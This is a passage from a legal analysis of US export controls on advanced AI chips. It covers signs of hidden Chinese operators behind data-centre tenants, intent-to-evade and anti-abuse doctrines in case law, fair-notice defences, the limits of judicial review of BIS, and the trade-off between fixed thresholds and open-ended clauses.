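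| Malaysia | Whether anyone re-exported chips that Speedmatrix had imported | The trade ministry is checking with customs and has never given Speedmatrix an export permit |

The Singapore inquiry can't directly settle the question under American law, because Singapore does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls. It does act against fraud, and a false declaration about a buyer could be fraud even if the sale was lawful there. In Malaysia, exports of advanced American AI chips have needed a permit since July 2025, according to Știrile ProTV's *Malaezia anchetează o filială Megaspeed, client Nvidia, suspectată de deturnarea cipurilor AI*. Any re-export since then without a permit would be unlawful, but the lack of a permit is not evidence that a re-export took place.

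### Signs of a hidden operator

The table lists the kinds of evidence in these cases. Compute use and technical control matter especially for AI.

| Evidence | What it can show | Innocent explanations | Who can usually see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money: who pays for the chips, lends to the company or receives its income | Who bears the risk, and who could take the business over | Lenders often take security over a whole business, and large customers may pay in advance | Banks and the seller; registers show some loans |
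| Officers: the same directors or secretary at two companies | That one group may be behind both | Singapore companies need a local director and secretary, and service firms supply them to many clients | Anyone with the company register |
| Addresses: shared, residential or non-existent premises | That a company has no real operations, or operates from another company's site | A small firm may use its accountant's address, and clerks make mistakes | Anyone who checks; carriers and installers |
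| Staff: shared employees, email accounts or managers | Whose instructions people follow | Engineers change jobs within a small industry, and companies second staff to partners | The companies, and suppliers who deal with the staff |
| Timing: a sale or new company just before or after a restriction | That the restriction prompted the change | A funding round or tax deadline may fall at the same time | Anyone with the register and the date of the restriction |
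| Use of compute: whose jobs run on the chips | Who benefits from the hardware | The user may be an ordinary customer paying a market price | The data centre operator |
| Technical control: who holds administrator passwords or can change the weights | Who can decide what the model or cluster does | A vendor may need access for repairs, or a licensor may want to protect its model | The companies and, for the chips, the operator |

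Evidence that is easy to change deserves less trust, whichever conclusion it supports. A company can get a new name, address and director within days, so a supplier learns little from a clean register. Giving up the passwords, replacing the engineers or finding a different source of money is much harder, because a group that does so may lose the business it wanted to keep. At both CSCC and Skycom, the name or owner changed on paper while the people stayed the same.

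A supplier should also avoid counting one fact several times. Megaspeed and Swiftdata have the same officers, but Swiftdata openly owns Megaspeed, and a parent often appoints the same people to its subsidiary, so the overlap adds almost nothing to what is already in the filings. If two companies claimed to be unrelated, the same overlap would be strong evidence against that claim.

The timing of a transfer also needs careful interpretation. Cadence's customer moved to Phytium within weeks of the freeze on CSCC, and the freeze was the obvious reason. The Skycom transfer took place five years before the press reports that led the banks to ask questions, so the banks would have learned little from its date alone.

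The people best placed to see the strongest evidence often have no legal duty to look for it. A chip seller knows who paid and where it delivered the servers. The data centre's operator knows which accounts run jobs, but may not know whose employees use them. Note 3 partly addresses this problem by requiring the seller to ask the operator.

### What outsiders could learn about Company B

A's 40 percent stake is on B's share register, so any competent check of B's ownership would find it. The data centre would have to report the stake to its chip supplier if it amounted to ownership or control under Note 3, and a cautious data centre operator would report it anyway.

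The operator may also be able to see that A uses 600 of the 1,000 chips, which is easy if A's engineers have accounts in A's name. If they use accounts that B created, the operator might notice that the connections come from China or that the jobs are much larger than B's business needs. Neither would be conclusive, since B could have staff in China or be training its own model.

If the operator refused to answer the supplier's questions, BIS would presume knowledge of a forbidden use. A truthful answer would be less damaging under the new control, because A's 600 chips are below its threshold. But if the site has no other chips, a full answer would reveal A as the main user, which matters under BIS's reading of the 2023 control. The operator therefore has reasons both to disclose A's use and to keep quiet about it.

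The licence between A and B would show that only A may update the weights. A supplier that saw the licence would know who controls the model's development but not who manages B, because a licensor may reserve updates simply to keep one version of its product in circulation.

Whether the engineer really owns his 25 percent is the hardest fact to establish. His name on the register and his old job at A are consistent with a genuine investment. Better evidence would be where he got the money for the shares, whether he keeps the dividends, and whether he has ever voted against A. A signed but undated form transferring the shares back to A, probably kept in a lawyer's safe, would come close to proof.

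A chip supplier is unlikely to see that form, and it doesn't have to. Under the headquarters test, it is enough that the supplier thought it highly probable that B's ultimate parent was in China. If the supplier requested B's bank statements for a credit check and they showed that A had paid for the engineer's shares, it would have good reason to stop the order and ask him why.

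## Intent to evade and fair notice: how far courts let a restriction stretch

Investigators may learn everything about Company B and find that each step in the reorganisation was lawful by itself. They could still try to apply the restriction by relying on an anti-evasion clause, which depends on why the parties acted, or by reading the restriction itself more widely, as BIS did with the 2023 chip control. Courts have set limits on both approaches, although few disputes over US export controls reach a judge.

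### What US export law forbids

A seller that ships a server without a required licence breaks the rules even if it made an honest mistake. Section 764.2(a) of the EAR, in BIS's *Enforcement and Protective Measures*, forbids any act the EAR prohibits and does not mention the seller's state of mind. Some licence requirements, such as the 2023 control, apply only if the seller knows certain facts, even if it does not know the law. The civil penalty can reach $300,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater.

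Section 764.2(h) forbids any transaction or other action taken "with intent to evade" the EAR, the Export Control Reform Act or a BIS order or licence, so it can cover steps that no other provision prohibits. The Act contains the same ban, according to the text on the legal database Casemine, so BIS does not need to stretch its own regulations to enforce it.

The government has to prove the intent of each person it accuses. If a Chinese developer buys chips through a shell company and the distributor suspects nothing, the developer may be guilty of evasion but the distributor is not. For a criminal conviction, the government must also prove that the person acted wilfully. An individual who is convicted faces up to 20 years in prison.

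The EAR do not define "evade". Treasury sanctions orders usually go further and forbid any transaction that "evades or avoids" the sanctions. Lawyers normally distinguish avoiding a rule, by arranging matters so that it doesn't apply, from evading it, which usually involves some pretence. A Chinese company that rents 700 H100s because 758 would need a licence has avoided the requirement, and BIS has little ground to object because it set the threshold. A company that rents 1,400 in the names of two front companies has evaded the requirement, because it has hidden how many chips one customer is renting.

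Pretence may also violate section 764.2(g), which forbids misleading statements to BIS, whether made directly or through someone else. BIS treats these statements as continuing. Suppose B said on the data centre's questionnaire for a chip order that no Chinese company would use the chips, and A began using them a year later. B would have to notify BIS immediately, even if its original answer was honest. A failure to notify may be easier to prove than an intent to evade, because investigators need only the questionnaire and the login records.

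Many of the people who arrange such deals are abroad, where American penalties are hard to enforce, so BIS also pressures their governments. In the November 2026 rule, BIS said the Commerce Department would watch for countries that tolerate evasion and might respond with import restrictions or new licence requirements.

### When courts look past the form

The classic American case, *Gregory v. Helvering* (1935), concerned a sham reorganisation. Evelyn Gregory owned a company that held valuable shares in another company, and she wanted to sell those shares without first paying tax on them as a dividend. In 1928 she formed a new corporation, had the shares transferred to it, dissolved it within days and received the shares herself. Each step met the wording of the tax law on reorganisations, but the Supreme Court taxed her as if she had received a dividend, calling the whole operation "a mere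 device which put on the form of a corporate reorganization".

In *Gregory v. Helvering*, the Supreme Court accepted that people may lawfully arrange their affairs to pay less tax. It set Gregory's motive aside and looked at what the new corporation had done, which was only to hold shares for a few days. The decision therefore helps a regulator against an empty company, but much less against one with customers and staff.

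The Court of Justice set out EU law's two-part test for abuse of rights in *Emsland-Stärke* (C-110/99, 2000). A German company exported starch products to Switzerland and collected EU export refunds. The goods returned to the EU unaltered almost at once, and the company profited because the import duty was lower than the refund. The objective part of the test is met when the parties formally observe the rules but defeat their purpose. The subjective part is met when they intend to gain an advantage by artificially creating the conditions for it. A national court may infer that intention from collusion between the exporter and the Swiss buyer.

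The Court also held that the company could not object that the law was too unclear, because repaying a refund is not a penalty and does not need the clear legal basis that a penalty does. For access restrictions, this means a regulator can use such a test more easily to refuse a licence or withdraw a benefit than to impose a fine.

### Accepting that circumvention may follow

EU sanctions law has its own ban on circumvention, and the Court of Justice explained what state of mind it requires in *Afrasiabi* (C-72/11, 2011). German prosecutors had charged three men over the supply of a furnace to an Iranian company that was not on the EU's sanctions list. The company allegedly intended to use the furnace to make missile parts for a listed organisation. The regulation prohibited people from taking part "knowingly and intentionally" in activities that circumvented the sanctions.

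The Court held that a person meets this standard if he aims at the forbidden result, or if he is aware that his participation may have that result and accepts the possibility. The standard therefore covers an exporter who hopes the furnace will make harmless ceramics but ships it knowing it may well serve the missile programme. In 2024 the EU wrote the same test into its main trade sanctions on Russia.

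Section 764.2(h) probably does not go as far. Section 764.2(e) of the EAR, on dealing in goods connected with a violation, uses the broader term "knowledge." The evasion clause uses "intent," which suggests that BIS must prove an aim to evade as well as an awareness of risk.

### Company A's commercial reasons

Suppose A set up B partly to sell to Indonesian customers and raise money from the investment fund, and partly because B could get chips that A could not buy. Section 764.2(h) does not specify whether a mixed motive is enough to establish intent to evade.

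The closest guidance is in another part of the EAR, which bars US companies from helping foreign boycotts such as the Arab League's boycott of Israel. BIS's *Evasion* gives the example of an American insurer that lawfully refuses to tell a boycotting country where it does business and is blacklisted. The next year, the insurer's annual report includes a list of every country where it operates for the first time, and the insurer mails the report to the boycotting country. BIS treats this as evasion unless the insurer made the change for a business reason unrelated to the boycott. The same section treats the use of dummy corporations as evasion, but it protects a company that restructures for legitimate business reasons and not solely to avoid the rules.

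These provisions do not apply to chips, but they use the same phrase, "intent to evade", so A could fairly argue that BIS should not read it more harshly in the chip rules. BIS could reply that it left the protection for restructuring out of section 764.2(h).

| Source | What the authorities must show | Effect of A's commercial reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Section 764.2(h) | Intent to evade | Uncertain, since the text does not require evasion to be the only aim |
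| Boycott rules, section 760.4 | A dummy company, or a restructuring solely to avoid the rules | A defence, if the reasons are genuine |
| *Gregory* | A transaction with no substance apart from its form | A strong point for A, because B has a business |
| *Emsland-Stärke* | A defeated purpose, and conditions that the parties created artificially | Helpful if they explain the arrangement as a whole |
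| *Afrasiabi* | Aiming at the forbidden result, or knowingly accepting that it may follow | Little help |

Section 764.2(h) covers "any transaction" and "any other action", so BIS could accept that B is a real company and still examine the rental separately. Serving the Indonesian customers explains why B rents 400 chips, but not why A's engineers use the other 600 under a contract in B's name. A might answer that B gets a lower price for a large order. But if A could have rented the same chips directly at the same price, it is harder to see what B's name adds, apart from keeping A's name off the contract.

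Even then, BIS would have to identify the provision A meant to evade. While the Affiliates Rule is suspended, BIS's published answers treat B as legally distinct from A. A's 600 chips are also below the threshold of the November 2026 control. If the 2023 control covers a data centre's primary user, as BIS maintains, the supplier needed a licence and BIS may have a case without the evasion clause. If it does not, A got its compute in a way the rules allowed, which is difficult to call evasion.

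The case against A is much stronger if the former chief engineer is its nominee. B would then be a restricted-country company under the headquarters test, and the nominee agreement would have concealed that. A commercial reason for setting up B would not explain why A hid its stake.

### Fair notice: Exxon and Epsilon

When a regulator interprets its rule broadly, the defendant's motive may not matter, and the main defence is fair notice. The Due Process Clause of the US Constitution bars the government from punishing someone under a rule whose meaning a reasonable person in that position could not have worked out beforehand.

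In May 2014 ExxonMobil signed eight documents with the Russian oil company Rosneft, whose president, Igor Sechin, signed on its behalf. The Treasury Department had sanctioned Sechin personally a few weeks earlier but had not blocked Rosneft. In 2017 it fined ExxonMobil $2 million, reasoning that the company had received a service from Sechin when he signed. ExxonMobil pointed out that American officials had publicly described the measures as aimed at Sechin's personal dealings. In *Exxon Mobil Corp. v. Mnuchin* (2019), a federal judge in Texas set the fine aside because neither the regulations nor the Treasury's public statements had given fair notice that the sanctions covered documents Sechin signed for Rosneft.

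An agency that loses a penalty for past conduct because the company lacked fair notice can still apply its reading of the rule in future. In *General Electric Co. v. EPA* (1995), the D.C. Circuit accepted the Environmental Protection Agency's interpretation of a rule on toxic waste but cancelled the fine, since the company could not have been expected to know of that interpretation.

Fair notice protects people who misunderstood the law but does little for those who should have recognised the facts. The Treasury fined Epsilon Electronics, a Californian company, about $4 million for 39 shipments of car stereos to a Dubai distributor that did business in Iran. In *Epsilon Electronics v. Treasury* (2017), the D.C. Circuit held that the Treasury needed to show only that Epsilon had reason to know the goods were meant for Iran, not that any had arrived. The court upheld the findings on 34 shipments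 but sent the last five back because the Treasury had not properly considered emails suggesting that the distributor would sell those goods in a Dubai shop. Epsilon later settled for $1.5 million.

### Rentals before November 2026

In a rental case, the fine would fall mainly on whoever sold the chips to the data centre, since the 2023 control applies to the shipment. BIS generally has five years to bring a civil case, so it could pursue a sale made in late 2023 until late 2028.

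*Epsilon* would help BIS prove the facts, because BIS would not need records of the tenant's later jobs if the seller knew, or had reason to know, that an operator was buying 2,000 H100s for a Chinese tenant. The seller's better defence is that it could not have known that such a sale needed a licence when the tenant would use only, say, 60 percent of the chips. BIS's older advice on computing services and its May 2025 statement on cloud providers support that defence.

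When BIS created the headquarters control in October 2023, it asked the public how to deal with Chinese companies that rent chips through cloud providers. Heim and Egan (2023), in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, replied that computing services allow more precise controls than the export of chips. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, advised that to restrict such access under its existing powers, BIS would have to rely on controls on the activities of "U.S. persons". Neither reply would make much sense if the new control already covered most of these rentals. BIS could answer that it was asking about the rentals the control did not cover, such as those by minority tenants.

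The wording of other export rules also favours the seller. A licence exception for computers, which BIS discussed in its 2009 opinion, barred nationals of five countries from accessing the machines "either physically or computationally". BIS therefore knew how to restrict remote use explicitly, but did not do so in the 2023 control.

Finally, confusion over the AI Diffusion Rule left suppliers unsure for about a year whether the control was still in force. A supplier that had trouble finding the rule was unlikely to guess an unpublished interpretation of it.

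BIS's best reply comes from the same 2009 opinion, which treats the service separately from the hardware. BIS advised that if a computer had been exported on condition that certain people not use it, the condition still applied when the owner used the computer to provide an unregulated service. It also warned that different facts could lead to different obligations. Unlike the Treasury in ExxonMobil's case, BIS does not seem to have told anyone that sellers could ship chips for a Chinese tenant.

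A court is likely to uphold a fine if the Chinese company paid for the chips or the operator bought them for that company alone. If the fine depends on the 50 percent test and the sale took place before November 2026, it is unlikely to survive a court that reaches the question of fair notice. That defence is not available for later sales because BIS has published its reading.

Suppliers must decide whether to disclose a possible violation before any court rules, because BIS has told those in violation to come forward. Under BIS's enforcement rules, a voluntary disclosure can reduce a penalty, and a deliberate decision not to disclose a significant apparent violation can increase it. Disclosure doesn't prevent a referral to the Justice Department, and it earns credit only if it arrives before the government has learned much the same facts elsewhere and begun an inquiry. A data centre operator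 that applies for a licence under the 90-day provision will probably have to name its Chinese tenant, so the supplier may have to disclose before the operator applies to receive credit. The supplier can file a short notice first and send the full account within 180 days, and it can maintain in both that the sale was lawful.

### Deference, and how rarely a court decides

Until 2024, American courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* and told judges to decide for themselves what a statute means. The decision bears on whether the Export Control Reform Act lets BIS require a licence when a data centre takes on a new customer. WilmerHale finds the agency's authority on this point unclear. But the Act gives the executive wide discretion, and judges tend to be cautious in national security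 cases.

The phrase "for an entity" is in a regulation, so *Loper Bright* doesn't directly govern it. Under *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019), a court defers to an agency's reading of its own regulation only if the text is genuinely ambiguous and the reading doesn't cause unfair surprise. Even if a judge finds the words ambiguous, a company could still challenge BIS's claim that the control "has never been" narrower as an unfair surprise.

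Getting such a ruling is difficult. Companies normally challenge federal agencies under the Administrative Procedure Act, but section 1762 of the Export Control Reform Act exempts BIS's functions from most of that statute, including its provisions on judicial review. BIS also cites section 1762 when it issues rules without first asking for comments. In penalty cases, an administrative law judge hears the case under BIS's *Administrative Enforcement Proceedings*, and the head of BIS makes the final decision.

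A company can still argue that BIS exceeded its legal powers, but that argument rarely succeeds. In *Changji Esquel Textile Co. v. Raimondo* (2022), a Chinese textile company challenged its place on the Entity List. The D.C. Circuit held that the Act ruled out ordinary review, and that the company had to show that BIS had violated a clear command in the statute, which the company had failed to do.

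A constitutional claim has better prospects, since courts are reluctant to read a statute as barring such claims unless Congress did so explicitly. A server maker in California could probably argue that it lacked fair notice, which is a constitutional claim, but a Malaysian operator with no presence in the United States might have no constitutional protection. Either company could defend itself by disputing what the rule means if the government prosecuted it, or perhaps if the government sued to collect an unpaid fine.

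Most companies settle before a court rules. Sigma-Aldrich, for example, settled before any court could review the ruling that made it liable as a successor. A supplier that depends on BIS for its next licence also has reason not to contest a past shipment. BIS's interpretation may therefore govern the industry for years without a judge ruling on it.

### Fixed limits or open-ended clauses

The chip rules show why regulators want open-ended clauses. The October 2022 controls covered powerful chips only if they could also exchange data with other chips above a set speed. Nvidia then made versions of its best chips for China, the A800 and H800, that reduced this speed but kept most of their other performance. BIS took a year to close the gap, dropping the speed criterion in October 2023. Nvidia then designed another chip to fit the new limits, and the US government restricted that chip in April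 2025.

Operators have reason to respond to the November 2026 threshold in the same way. According to National Law Review, three of Nvidia's 72-chip B300 racks come to about 11.7 million TPP, or 97 percent of the limit. An operator can sell Chinese customers any number of three-rack packages, provided the sites are not linked and, if BIS is right about the 2023 control, no customer takes more than half of a data centre. If an evasion clause covered such packages, BIS would not have to anticipate every design.

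The objection to an intent test is that a supplier cannot assess a risk it can't define. If three racks are lawful unless somebody meant to evade the rule, a Malaysian operator has to judge its customer's motives, and it may refuse Chinese customers altogether or buy chips from a Chinese maker. CSET had warned BIS that restricting rentals would encourage foreign substitutes and reduce what the United States could see of China's AI work. An intent test also favours companies that write little down. If two companies set up identical subsidiaries, the one whose lawyers had candidly recorded the effect of the chip rules would have more trouble defending itself.

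In 2023, BIS chose to require notice rather than ban exports of some chips just below its limits. *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (Mondaq, 2023) says that chips that stayed under the new threshold but went against the rule's original intention could fall into a "gray zone", where the seller had to notify BIS before exporting. The seller didn't have to prove its motives, and BIS could object before the chips left. Similarly, requiring companies to report large Chinese tenants just below 12 million TPP would give BIS the information it wants with less burden than a vague prohibition.

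Advance rulings could also reduce the uncertainty. The cloud company behind the 2009 opinion wrote to BIS in October 2008 and three months later received an answer that the whole industry relied on for years. Such exchanges may be getting rarer, as *Mind the Gap* (Powers, 2026) describes a Commerce Department that is emphasising enforcement and engaging less with industry. Companies also have a reason not to ask. If B wrote to BIS describing A's 600 chips and received an unfavourable answer, neither B nor anyone who had seen the letter could later claim that the rule was unclear.
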